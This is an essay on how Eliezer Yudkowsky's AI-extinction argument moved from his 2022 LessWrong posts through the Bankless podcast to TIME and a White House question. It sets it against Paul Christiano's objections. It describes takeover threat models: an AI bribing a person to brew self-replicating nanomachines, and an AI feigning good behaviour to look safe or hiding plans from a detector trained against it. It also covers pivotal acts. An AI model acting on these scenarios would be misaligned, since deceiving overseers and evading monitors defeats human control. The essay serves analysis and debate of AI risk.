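# How Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI pessimism moved from LessWrong to the mainstream press, 2022 to 2023

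## Yudkowsky, LessWrong and the order of events

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer and researcher who has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and in 2009 he founded LessWrong, a discussion forum where he published much of his writing. In the spring of 2022 he told the forum's readers that AI would very probably kill everyone. By the end of March 2023 he had made the same argument on a podcast and in TIME magazine, and a television reporter had quoted a line of it in a question to the White House press secretary.

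### Yudkowsky and MIRI

Yudkowsky left school in the eighth grade because of poor health and did not attend high school or college. TIME's contributor page, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, dates his work on AI safety to 2001 and describes him as "widely regarded as a founder of the field". He had founded MIRI in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up AI development. He then came to fear what such systems might do, and from 2005 the institute worked on ways to manage the danger. It took its present name in 2013.

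In December 2020 Nate Soares, a senior colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, wrote that the research programme the institute had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI quoted that verdict again in its 2024 strategy update. The gloomy posts of 2022 therefore came about sixteen months after MIRI had publicly admitted that its main line of work was not succeeding. In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) described broad public communication and policy change as its new top priority. It had turned in that direction during 2023 and announced the change in January 2024, nine months after the TIME article, so it is hard to attribute the coverage of March 2023 to an institute already organised to seek it.

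Journalists had interviewed Yudkowsky years before 2022. The science writer John Horgan interviewed him on video in 2008 and later published a long written interview with him, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, on Scientific American's blog network. Horgan enjoyed his company but found his beliefs preposterous, and thought his prose had "the arrogance of the autodidact". Asked what he tells strangers at parties, Yudkowsky answered "I'm a decision theorist" (decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose). TIME's editors also describe him that way, as do the hosts of the Bankless podcast in the *Full Transcript* of their interview. Each outlet seems to have taken his credentials more or less from him, which is perhaps unavoidable because he has no degree or university post to cite.

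### The terms of the argument

A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms any human, and humanity as a whole, at every mental task. Nobody had built one in 2022. Yudkowsky thinks one could arrive quickly because a sufficiently capable AI could improve AI, including itself. In the Horgan interview he described this process with a single ratio, k. Suppose that an improvement of size δ lets the system find a further improvement of size kδ, then one of size k²δ, and so on. If k stays above 1 for long enough, each improvement is larger than the last, and the result is what the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. If k stays below 1, the improvements shrink and the total gain never exceeds δ/(1 − k), which is twice the first improvement when k is one half.

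Yudkowsky treated the value of k as an empirical fact that nobody yet knew. He argued, however, that computer chess had not shown diminishing returns once programs passed the human level, and that early humans had not needed exponentially larger brains than chimpanzees to become much more capable. Horgan had called the idea an escapist fantasy that distracts people from war and climate change. Yudkowsky answered that one cannot forecast empirical facts by psychoanalysing the people who believe in them.

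Alignment is the problem of giving an AI goals and behaviour that people would accept. Yudkowsky argues that intelligence does not produce good goals by itself. His usual example is an imaginary AI that ranks all outcomes by the number of paperclips in them. By that standard, the AI would not be making a mistake if it turned everything into paperclips. It would not need to hate people to do this, since they are "made of atoms that it can use for something else".

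Extinction risk is the chance that AI kills all or nearly all people. People in the field often ask one another for their estimate of it, which they call "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". Yudkowsky told Horgan that the risk would be small if there were no intelligence explosion, if the methods engineers develop for controlling weak AIs also worked on strong ones, or if every sufficiently advanced mind turned out to be kind. He thought such a world improbable. He also qualified his own image of children "killed by nanomachines in their sleep", saying that he did not know what the final hours would be like. Short news stories can easily leave out such caveats.

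The TIME article is about stopping large training runs by international agreement. A training run is the long computation, on many specialised chips (GPUs), that produces an AI model. Someone who knew Yudkowsky only from his earlier Scientific American interview would not have predicted the article. Asked in that interview what he would do as king of the world, he said he did not see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long, given how common computers already were.

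### Who read LessWrong

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began in 2006 on how to correct errors in one's own thinking. According to *History of Less Wrong*, a page on the forum itself, Yudkowsky had made less progress on AI safety than he wanted, so he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the work required, in order to find and train people who could do it. He seeded LessWrong with daily essays, now known as the Sequences. He also wrote a long Harry Potter story that taught the same lessons. A quarter of the 1,636 respondents to the forum's 2013 survey said they had discovered the site through it. Activity fell so far in 2015 and 2016 that some users declared the site dead, as the forum's team recounts in *A Brief History of LessWrong*. A new team under Oliver Habryka took over in 2017 and revived it.

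Figures on the readership just before the events of 2022 are poor. *2022 Survey Results* lists past surveys, which had 166 respondents in 2009, 3,083 in 2016 and 186 in 2022. In between, Jacobs (2020) reported only 61 responses to an unofficial survey in *2020 LessWrong Demographics Survey Results*. These numbers do not track the size of the audience, since Habryka's donation appeal, *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), put the growth in activity since 2017 at four to five times, over a period when the surveys were shrinking. The best available data come from a 2023 survey of 558 users, taken after Yudkowsky had become much better known. Three quarters were men, most were between 25 and 35, and nearly half lived in the United States. The typical job was in computing or another technical field.

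The forum was important because of a small group within that audience. Habryka claimed that the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies had "clearly been heavily influenced by ideas from LessWrong". The claim deserves some skepticism, because he was asking for about three million dollars at the time and people can be influenced by ideas from the site without reading it. His evidence about safety researchers is stronger, because he quotes named staff of Google DeepMind and Anthropic on particular posts that changed how they understood their field.

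There is less evidence of journalists reading LessWrong, though some certainly knew it. Tom Chivers, a former BuzzFeed science correspondent, published a book in 2019 about the forum and the movement around it. But a survey of 186 volunteers cannot show how many reporters were reading the forum in 2022. The TIME article printed an argument that had begun on the forum, and it also brought readers there. Many of the forum's measures of activity peaked in 2023, and Habryka credits the peak largely to the launch of ChatGPT, Yudkowsky's second post of 2022 and the TIME article.

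### Opinion, news and two ways of changing a claim

TIME published Yudkowsky's article in "Ideas", its opinion section. The writer of an opinion article argues for a conclusion in their own name, and editors do not endorse that conclusion by printing it. A news reporter tells readers what happened and who said what, and should attribute contested claims to the people who make them and, where there is time, ask someone who disagrees. Much of what followed the TIME article was reaction reports, a kind of news that takes less work because a journalist writes it from a published text without new interviews.

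An invented example shows the difference between an opinion article and a news report. A hydrologist publishes an opinion article in a local paper, with four pages of measurements, in which she writes, "The old dam will probably fail in a major flood unless the council lowers the reservoir, and the council should be willing to evacuate the valley while it does so." A news report on it might read, "A hydrologist has urged the council to lower the reservoir, warning that the dam could fail. The council's engineer said it passed inspection in May."

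Simplification leaves out steps or qualifications of an argument without changing its author's claim. "Dam likely to fail in a major flood if reservoir stays full, says hydrologist" is a simplification because it omits the hydrologist's measurements but keeps her claim. Distortion leads readers to credit the author with a claim the text does not make. "Hydrologist: empty the valley now" is a distortion because she asked the council to be willing to evacuate under a stated condition. Both headlines are short and omit nearly everything she wrote, so length doesn't show whether a headline distorts. An omission becomes a distortion when the missing words limited the claim, and reasonable people will disagree about where that happens in a sentence with several conditions.

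### The timeline

- 1 April 2022: Yudkowsky posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong.
- 5 June 2022: He posted *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) would be lethal.
- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- 20 February 2023: A podcast known mainly for cryptocurrency released Bankless' *We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), which runs for an hour and 38 minutes.
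- 29 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, released an open letter asking AI companies to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) gives the same date for the signature of Bengio, the institute's founder and one of the best-known researchers in the field.
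- 29 March 2023: TIME published Yudkowsky's reply to the letter, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*.
- 30 March 2023: A reporter asked about the claim at the White House.

The steps from the first post to the White House question took two days less than a year, but they were unevenly spaced. More than eight months passed between the second post and the podcast, and ChatGPT was released in that time. Everything after the podcast took 38 days. Each step may have led to the next. It is equally possible that ChatGPT made editors and podcast hosts want someone to talk about the dangers of AI, and that Yudkowsky, who had been available for twenty years, was an obvious person to ask. The Bankless hosts' description of the episode begins with their wish to do something on AI and lists ChatGPT first among the topics.

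The last item on the list is similarly ambiguous. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), an official transcript, identifies the questioner only as Peter; Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, a report for The Independent, gives his full name and his employer, Fox News. Doocy first asked about the pause letter. He then quoted "an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute" as saying that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People laughed. He named neither Yudkowsky nor TIME, and Jean-Pierre replied only about the letter, saying "We have seen the letter." Yudkowsky's words had reached the White House in under two days, but they were attached to the letter, and he had written his article because he thought the letter asked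 for too little.

### The questions and the evidence

Different kinds of evidence can help establish whether the argument reached the press through these steps or by other routes, and what changed on the way. Comparing a news report with the text it describes can show what the reporter kept, cut or altered, but not why. The people involved can describe their motives, though they may misremember and often have a stake in how the story comes out. Counts of newspaper articles measure how much coverage there was, and when, without distinguishing careful articles from careless ones. Experiments in which researchers give different texts to different groups and compare the answers can isolate a message's effect on readers, but they can't show how many people saw that message outside the experiment.

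Tracing how an idea spread is the hardest of these tasks, because similar ideas may have spread by different paths. Habryka quotes Matt Clifford, who helped prepare Britain's 2023 AI summit, about a visit he made to China during the preparations. Clifford was struck that officials, companies and academics there sorted AI risks much as a LessWrong post would, but he said he did not know how much of the resemblance was causal.

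## The 2022 forum posts

By November 2021 Yudkowsky had already told LessWrong's readers, in a published chat log, that he saw no way out through hard work alone and that people should try to die with more dignity. His post of 1 April 2022, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", expanded that remark into an essay. *AGI Ruin* gave his reasons two months later. The two posts make the argument more fully than a podcast or a magazine page could, and they are the texts to compare later versions with.

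### "Death With Dignity"

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on the forum, summarises the April post as three claims. The first is that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a strategy that could plausibly work. The second is that people should maximise the log odds of survival, and the third is that the way to do that is to adopt the mindset Yudkowsky calls dying with dignity. The reply accepts the first two for the sake of argument but objects to the third, arguing that the mindset is demotivating.

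If p is the probability that humanity survives, the odds of survival are p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2 the unit is a bit, and every doubling of the odds adds one bit. Going from one chance in a million to two adds a bit, and so does going from one chance in three to one in two. This lets people who disagree about how bad things are agree about how much a piece of work helps. A commenter imagined a research success that lowers one person's estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and a gloomier person's from 99% to 98%. The risk halves in the first case and hardly changes in the second, but the gains in log odds are similar, at about 1.2 bits and 1.0 bits. Another commenter noticed that average log odds can favor the option with the lower overall chance of survival. A coin toss between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival gives a 0.55% chance overall, which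 is better than a certain 0.5%, but its average log odds are lower.

Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with a project that doubles humanity's chance of survival "from 0% to 0%". Forum readers disagreed about what the zeros meant. One saw no reason to doubt his word, and another could not tell whether he meant 0.1 or 0.00000001. A colleague at MIRI replied that the figure was obviously not literal, and that he would not believe odds of one in a billion if Yudkowsky gave them. *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for the winter gathering Secular Solstice, quotes the line with "approximately" added before each zero. The speaker told the audience that the post had appeared on April Fools' Day and that it was hard to know how seriously to take it.

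The same colleague explained the joke in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares had approved. Only the title and the answer to the sixth question were in jest, the latter because it half pretended that the rest of the post was a joke too. The rest was Yudkowsky's honest opinion. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and its staff did not all share his estimate. In a survey a year earlier, five of them had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent. A reporter who trusted Yudkowsky's title would have attributed to MIRI a policy it did not have.

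The post also warned readers against doing anything desperate. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" but in 80 seconds* paraphrases the passage as saying that an action far outside the normal range that looks bad to many people probably is bad, and that nobody should act rashly in the belief that they are serving humanity. A short account could easily omit this warning, which would matter because a reader told only that everyone is about to die might wonder what Yudkowsky thinks people are entitled to do about it.

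### How confident "AGI Ruin" is, and on what conditions

*AGI Ruin* consists of 43 numbered points, preceded by three preliminary ones numbered −3 to −1. The preliminary points contain most of the limits on the claim. Yudkowsky set a very low bar for success, saying he would accept a powerful AI with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. He wrote that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He denied that the problem was impossible in principle. He thought that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He also thought that ordinary science could find the answers without the textbook, given a century and unlimited retries.

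His prediction was therefore conditional on people building AI with the techniques they have, on the current path or one they could easily switch to, and needing to succeed in time and on the first attempt that counts. Given those conditions, he was close to certain. He wrote that even "please don't disassemble literally everyone with probability roughly 1" was more than the field was on course to get. But he gave no overall percentage and no year. He said some of his analysis was bound to be mistaken, "though not necessarily in a hopeful direction", and he left room for a "positive model violation", or miracle, in which his understanding of the problem turns out to be wrong in humanity's favour.

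A fair one-sentence summary might be that, barring a surprise, the first AI able to kill everyone will do so if people build it with anything like present methods. "AI will kill everyone" omits both conditions. Whether that simplifies or distorts the claim depends on how likely one thinks the conditions are to fail, and Yudkowsky thought that very unlikely.

The most detailed objections came two weeks later from Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center and had earlier led alignment work at OpenAI. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, the latter "mostly stated without argument". The first agreement is that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, so a journalist looking for a sceptic to balance Yudkowsky would not have found one in Christiano.

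### Whether a superhuman AI could kill everyone

Yudkowsky began by arguing that AI is not limited to human levels of ability. His example was AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself, without studying human games. He inferred that a general AI could surpass people in other fields just as quickly, too fast for anyone to react.

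Yudkowsky then described one way an AI could kill people. The AI gets onto the internet and emails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order. It bribes or persuades someone who does not know they are dealing with an AI to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and elements in the air. They spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's bloodstreams and strike everywhere at once. Yudkowsky called this a "lower-bound model". He meant that a superintelligence could do at least this well and might find a better method, so his argument does not depend on this particular one.

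Christiano thought the story very unlikely. He argued that before any AI could build such machines, other systems would either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have transformed human research. He also argued that an AI could not easily lie low until it was strong enough, because developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things and the training weeds out those that don't. But he agreed that a takeover could look like an abrupt coup, and that people would have very little chance of keeping control if strongly superhuman, unaligned systems were already running. His objection weakens the story's plot much more than its ending. Newspaper readers are likely to remember the plot, so the most quotable part of this premise is also the easiest to attack.

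Yudkowsky also argued that people could not simply decide not to build AGI, because the hardware was already common, as he had told Horgan, and algorithms kept improving. Two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, he wrote, five others will be able to. If the big companies all held back, that would only buy time, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely "across the whole Earth". He mentioned that exception in passing and did not recommend it, but nine months later, in TIME, he asked for something close to it. Readers still dispute what the passage means. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a point-by-point review of the post on LessWrong, a commenter rejected the review's reading and argued that a treaty would help a great deal, though it could not last forever.

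In 2022, Yudkowsky proposed a "pivotal act", one very large action by which the first group with an aligned AI stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. His standard example was to "burn all GPUs". He immediately added that he did not advocate this and had chosen it to show roughly how powerful the AI would need to be. He said he expected every real pivotal act to remain outside what people can discuss politely.

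Christiano called the notion misguided. He argued that aligned AIs could reduce the danger gradually, by speeding up safety research and by demonstrating the risk convincingly. A company powerful enough to shut down the world's computers could also dictate a new world order, and states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought that restricting powerful computers through ordinary politics would be an unusual success by historical standards, but still much more likely than Yudkowsky thought human survival was. Yudkowsky's later TIME article, which appeals to governments, suggests that he moved some way towards Christiano's view of politics.

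### One attempt

Yudkowsky wrote that "practically all of the real lethality" comes from having to succeed on the first critical try. Engineers normally learn from failures, and they can do so with weak AI systems, but a serious mistake with a system capable of killing everyone would leave nobody to correct it. He thought that if people could go back four years after every catastrophe and start again, they would work out within a hundred years which bright ideas worked.

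He compared AI researchers to young scientists who start out optimistic, see their hopes fail and become cynical veterans who warn the next generation. His example was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project on AI, whose organisers expected a carefully selected group to make significant progress on language, abstraction or self-improvement by working together for one summer. He argued that the first bad surprise in building a superintelligence would kill the young optimists before they could become veterans.

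Christiano thought Yudkowsky was conflating two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can learn nothing about it from earlier experiments. He accepted only the first. Researchers could already make ordinary progress, he argued, because they had small-scale models of alignment failures, open theoretical questions, and standards for understanding AI systems that they could not yet meet. In his view, nothing forces a company to do this work before it builds something dangerous, which makes the institutional problem much harder but the scientific one only somewhat harder.

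This may be the most useful of the 2022 objections. Yudkowsky had conceded, in the same numbered point, that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems. The two men disagreed about how much that information would be worth, which would be hard to convey in a headline about a first and only chance.

### Safety learned in training

Much of the technical part of the post concerns distribution shift, a change between the situations in which a system learned its behaviour and those in which it later has to act. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can train a lethal AI by letting it act and then correcting its mistakes, because the first mistake is fatal. Developers must therefore train it while it is too weak to do harm, and hope that its good behaviour carries over when it grows stronger. But a stronger system has options that the weak one lacked, such as fooling its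 operators. He adds that a system that understands its position may also behave well in order to look safe, and from then on the operators can learn very little from its good behaviour.

His supporting example was human evolution. Natural selection optimised people only for passing on their genes, and for a long time their behaviour roughly served that end, until they became capable enough to invent contraception. Their abilities carried over to new conditions, even to landing on the Moon, but the goal of passing on genes did not. He concluded that "capabilities generalize further than alignment". He thought several safeguards might break at about the same time after a sudden jump in an AI's ability.

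Christiano answered that no foreseeable way of building AI requires one large leap from weak to strong, and that developers can keep training a system as it gradually improves. He preferred to compare AI training to animal breeding rather than evolution, because people shape an AI deliberately. He thought that humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely have stayed friendly across the present range of human behaviour, although the effect might break down at abilities far beyond it. He also saw no reason why researchers could not study deceptive AI in advance. Yet he agreed that training a system to maximise a reward does not generally make it want the reward, and that there is probably no reward he would be happy to see an arbitrarily intelligent AI pursue as hard as it could.

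Events since 2022 have fitted the gradual picture better than the sudden one. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that the methods that aligned GPT-3 never had to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only had to get from one version to the next. A commenter replied that small steps stop helping once an AI is clever enough to wait for the right moment to act, because its developers are then relying on it to do nothing drastic before they can update their defences. Four years of gradual progress cannot settle this disagreement, because Yudkowsky's warning was about systems stronger than any built by 2026.

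### Reading a model's goals from the inside

Yudkowsky did not think researchers could make up for poor behavioural evidence by looking inside the system. A modern AI model consists of a huge number of values adjusted during training, and he wrote that people had no idea what was going on inside these "giant inscrutable matrices". Researchers could draw interesting graphs of which words a model was attending to, he said, but the graphs did not help anyone who needed to know whether it was planning to kill them.

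Yudkowsky also argued that discovering a medium-strength AI's murderous plans does not teach anyone to build a strong AI without them, and that a less careful company may run its own version anyway. He added that using the discovery in training could make matters worse. If developers penalise every bad thought their detector picks up, they partly train the system to have better thoughts and partly train it to have bad ones the detector misses.

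Christiano called Yudkowsky "unreasonably pessimistic" on this subject and mostly ignorant of the current state of the research. He agreed that the problem was hard and said he might have sympathised with the same claims if Yudkowsky had made them with moderate confidence. He also disputed the related claim that people could not check an AI's proposals, arguing that in almost every field of research it is far easier to verify an idea than to come up with it. Yudkowsky's description of the state of knowledge has held up better on this premise than on the other four. Two commenters on the 2026 review, who were arguing about something else, agreed that nobody could yet say what a model's preferences really were. Their agreement supports his description of the present but doesn't show that the research must fail.

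### No plan

The post ends by criticizing the field of AI safety. Yudkowsky thought most safety researchers chose problems on which they could appear to succeed and publish, and that another billion dollars in funding would produce mostly noise. "There's no plan", he wrote. He argued that in a world that was going to survive, key people would have had a written plan decades earlier, and half of those who went into string theory would have gone into alignment instead. Such a world would not leave the job of finding fatal flaws to "one tired guy with health problems".

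Yudkowsky's concrete evidence included MIRI's own failure to find a mathematical description of an agent that lets people shut it down but doesn't try to cause the shutdown. Christiano thought this proved little, because society had spent very little effort on alignment and MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. He doubted that worlds where humanity survives have the kind of plan Yudkowsky wanted. He placed more hope in AI systems that could help with alignment research before they became catastrophically dangerous.

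He nevertheless agreed that many safety projects were not addressing the key difficulties, and that no current plan had a high chance of working without a lot of revision. He did not accept that only Yudkowsky could have written such a list. He said that a report from his own centre described at least ten difficulties as serious as the roughly twenty technical ones in the post, with about half of them overlapping.

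Christiano concluded that Yudkowsky raised many good considerations but made assertions "much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". He wrote that if twenty years of experience really supported Yudkowsky's intuitions, they should produce better predictions than other people's, and he offered to compete. Commenters on the 2026 review were still arguing over who had won. One thought Christiano was ahead, though not by a wide margin, and added that he seemed to have lost a bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad and now gave only a 40% chance to the slow economic take-off he had once expected.

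### What an outsider would have made of the posts

In the first few lines of *AGI Ruin*, posted in June 2022, Yudkowsky called it "a poorly organized list of individual rants". He explained that he had tried several times to write a well-organised one and failed, and that the alternative was publishing nothing. He assumed that readers already knew two ideas and why they were true. One is orthogonality, the technical name for the point of his paperclip example. The other is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will want many of the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. He wrote that anyone who did not know them needed "a different introduction than this one".

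The vocabulary gets harder further on. An AI is "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or turn it off. A "CEV-style Sovereign" acts unsupervised on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. The tone is another obstacle. Yudkowsky wrote about himself in the third person and complained that humanity "still has only one gamepiece" able to produce such a list. He meant this as bad news, but others could easily quote it as evidence of vanity.

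Forum readers also had trouble with the post's form. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who says he does not work in AI safety, wrote a long response, *On AGI Ruin*, after anonymous sponsors paid for his time. He welcomed the post as the "definitive list" of Yudkowsky's rants on the subject. Another reader found the original too long and wrote *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*. A commenter then began rewording the summary for general audiences and asked for the entire section on pivotal acts to be removed, calling it "wildly inappropriate" for a technology executive or a senior officer. The summariser kept the section because it was a key part of the original, but removed the mention of burning GPUs and described pivotal acts in general terms. People friendly to the argument were simplifying it months before journalists had the chance.

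In the comments under the April post, a newcomer who had recognised Yudkowsky's name from his essays on rationality asked whether AI would destroy the planet with no hope of survival, and why everyone there agreed. Regulars answered that they did not all agree, and one, who worked at MIRI, called "no hope" an overstatement. The newcomer returned after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November and described the forum as cult-like. One person's bad experience is weak evidence of how outsiders read the post, but it was natural to mistake it for a consensus that there was no hope, and it took replies from several insiders to correct that.

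Other commenters argued about whether Yudkowsky was good at public relations. One said his brother had decided not to worry about AI because Yudkowsky seemed like an alarmist with a "culty" manner. Another replied that far fewer people would believe in the problem without him. A third thought he was extremely good at getting attention but terrible at getting people to do what he wanted. Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky, a careful list of 46 numbered points, was probably never going to spread as widely as the original. *Christiano on agreement/disagreement with Yudkowsky*, a short post recommending the reply, prefers Christiano's reasoning but admits that it lacks the original's "rhetorical oomph".

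### The press in 2022

It is unclear whether any newspaper or magazine cited either post in 2022. The responses that can be confidently traced are rebuttals, summaries, a newsletter and a speech, all from people on the forum or close to it. These are weak evidence about press coverage, because a feature writer could easily have quoted a line without anyone on LessWrong mentioning it.

In a comment under Christiano's reply that is evidently by Yudkowsky, he wrote that the tone of talk about AI safety had shifted quickly once he "was first to say everybody's dead", and he urged people who disagreed to speak up too. One reader replied that the June post had left him more hopeful, because he had expected it to contain some new obstacle and it did not. MIRI stopped publishing its newsletter after July 2022 and resumed in April 2024.

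## The Bankless interview and the long interviews after it

Bankless is a podcast about cryptocurrency and how to invest in it. On 20 February 2023 its hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, released an interview with Yudkowsky. They had not studied AI risk, and he explained to them most of what he had written in *AGI Ruin* eight months earlier.

### How a cryptocurrency show came to host him

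The hosts had wanted a general episode about AI. Many people were thinking about ChatGPT, and it had written Adams a poem that he found heartfelt. Adams had also read much of Yudkowsky's writing and had heard him on Sam Harris's podcast in 2018. The show's audience also had a tie to MIRI, because some cryptocurrency holders, including Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, had donated to it. Yudkowsky had time for podcasts because he was on sabbatical, burned out after twenty years of work on the problem. He told the hosts that he had no concrete hopes for the interview and had come on "as an experiment".

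Adams and Hoffman had planned to end with a discussion of cryptocurrency, the metaverse and AI, but they never got to it. In the introduction they recorded afterwards, which opens the *Full Transcript*, Hoffman explained that they could not go on with their agenda "because... what was the point?" Adams told listeners to skip the episode if they were not ready for an existential crisis, and compared the experience to receiving a terminal diagnosis. He thought he and Hoffman had been "caught flat-footed". He wanted to refute Yudkowsky but admitted, "I don't even know enough to fully disagree with anything he's saying."

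The hosts' admitted ignorance weakened the interview as journalism. They asked sensible questions, but neither could tell a good answer from a bad one, and they had invited nobody who could. Their ignorance also had an advantage, because Adams asked what he called the questions of "the 10-year-old in me", and Yudkowsky had to answer without assuming that his listeners knew the forum's vocabulary.

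### The argument as he spoke it

Adams began by asking how worried people should be about ChatGPT. "Zero", Yudkowsky said, because it was too limited to do serious harm or much good. He hoped the technology would stall at that level or one generation later, and that ten years of slow progress would follow. He didn't expect this, since even if investors wasted 99% of ten billion dollars, the rest would buy some real advances.

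Yudkowsky explained superintelligence through share prices, which suited the audience. An ordinary investor who picks a company at random cannot forecast next week's price better than the market does. The price may turn out to be wrong, but it already reflects everything the investor knows. Yudkowsky called such a price efficient relative to that investor. Chess engines are efficient in the same way when they choose moves. A move by Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, may not be the best possible, but any move a human player prefers will be worse. He said a superintelligence would be efficient relative to all of humanity on every subject.

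Yudkowsky also used chess to answer people who asked exactly how an AI would kill them. Nobody can predict Stockfish's next move without playing as well as Stockfish, but anyone can predict that it will win. In the same way, he claimed to know the result of a conflict with a superintelligence without knowing its course. This is easier to defend than the detailed plot that Christiano had attacked in 2022. But the comparison assumes that people and the AI are opponents, which sceptics about alignment problems dispute. It also assumes that the two sides start with equal pieces. Stockfish loses to a competent amateur if it has only a king and a pawn, and people would start a conflict with an AI holding nearly all the factories, laboratories and money.

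Yudkowsky then described how an AI might gain its advantage. A laboratory gets ten times as many chips or finds a better algorithm, and its AI crosses some threshold, most obviously the ability to write the next AI. "That snowballs", he said. He used the history of Go programs as his example instead of the ratio k from the Horgan interview. By his account, Go programs went from competing with professionals to challenging the world champion in about a year. DeepMind then took about another year to build a program that learned the game from scratch.

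Yudkowsky described the same secret attack as in the June 2022 post, which ends with "everybody on earth falls over dead in the same second". He again allowed that a smarter AI might find a better method. In the comments under the *Full Transcript*, one reader objected that no amount of intelligence can supply data from experiments that nobody has done. On this view, the AI would need large factories and a lot of money, and people would probably notice.

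When Adams asked whether people would see the disaster coming, Yudkowsky made a nearly formal prediction that superintelligence would kill everyone before weaker AIs had killed a million people. The prediction would be false if weaker AIs killed a million people first. If he is right, governments will not get a disaster on that scale to frighten them into acting.

### What survived from the 2022 list

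The premise that safe behaviour learned in training will not last stayed almost the same, including the example of contraception, but Yudkowsky added the example of ice cream. Evolution gave people a taste for honey and fatty meat, and ice cream satisfies that taste better than anything their ancestors could find. He guessed that an AI trained to predict humans might likewise come to prefer artificial things that resemble humans but are easier to predict, though he called this guess "very unreliable". He also set a low standard for success, which was an AI that could copy a strawberry down to its cells without destroying the world. It did not have to understand morality, but he still thought nobody knew how to build it.

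He still believed that people get only one attempt, though he now thought fifty years of unlimited retries would be enough, down from the century he had allowed in June. He illustrated the problem with imaginary bombs made from laundry detergent that spit out gold as they get larger, until one is large enough to ignite the atmosphere. Nobody can calculate what size that is. The analogy makes it clearer than the 2022 post did why companies would keep going. It also shows why he thought AI was harder to control than nuclear weapons, which produce no gold and have effects everyone understands.

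Yudkowsky reduced the premise about looking inside a model to a phrase, "giant inscrutable matrices", and left out his argument that finding an AI's murderous plans would not teach anyone to build an AI without them. In a later session with listeners he was kinder to this research than he had been in June, and described Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of AI models, as "unabashedly good". He dropped the terms "corrigible" and "pivotal act", and softened the idea of burning all GPUs to an AI that turns them into Rubik's cubes.

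Yudkowsky told the hosts, "I have no winning strategy", and said that most of MIRI's research had not worked out. He also admitted that his view was not the consensus. Near the end Adams, returning to the comparison with a terminal diagnosis, asked which other doctors he and Hoffman should consult. Yudkowsky recommended Christiano as the person with a coherent technical view who disagreed with him, and he also named Robin Hanson, among others. Bankless interviewed Hanson eight weeks later, on 17 April, in *Eliezer is Wrong. We’re NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson*, an episode that includes a discussion of whether to pause AI.

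He was less generous to François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library and had written an essay against the intelligence explosion. A commenter under the *Full Transcript* thought it absurd to imply that someone with Chollet's background had no coherent technical view, particularly since Yudkowsky's own arguments were mostly verbal analogies. Yudkowsky evidently replied himself, saying that he had already refuted Chollet's essay and that any sensible reader could compare the two. Another commenter agreed that the essay was poor. The hosts could not have known about this dispute, and their listeners heard only Yudkowsky's side.

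Yudkowsky also kept most of the qualifications to his claim. He said that kind and trustworthy artificial minds were possible in principle, that he was certainly wrong about something, and that he would not keep fighting if he had "literally zero hope". Asked how long people had, he said "How the hell would I know?" He mentioned three years and fifteen years, but found fifty hard to imagine without some great catastrophe.

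His hosts were less careful with those limits. Bankless (2023), in the episode's YouTube description, summarized the main claim as "we are on the cusp of developing AI that will destroy humanity". "On the cusp" is a fair description of three years but not of fifteen. Bankless (2023) went further on the sales page for a digital collectible: "According to Eliezer, we're already too late. Humanity is doomed." He had said he was not sure enough time was left. The sales page distorts his claim by attributing to him a certainty he had disclaimed, even though its makers admired him and had just spent well over an hour talking to him.

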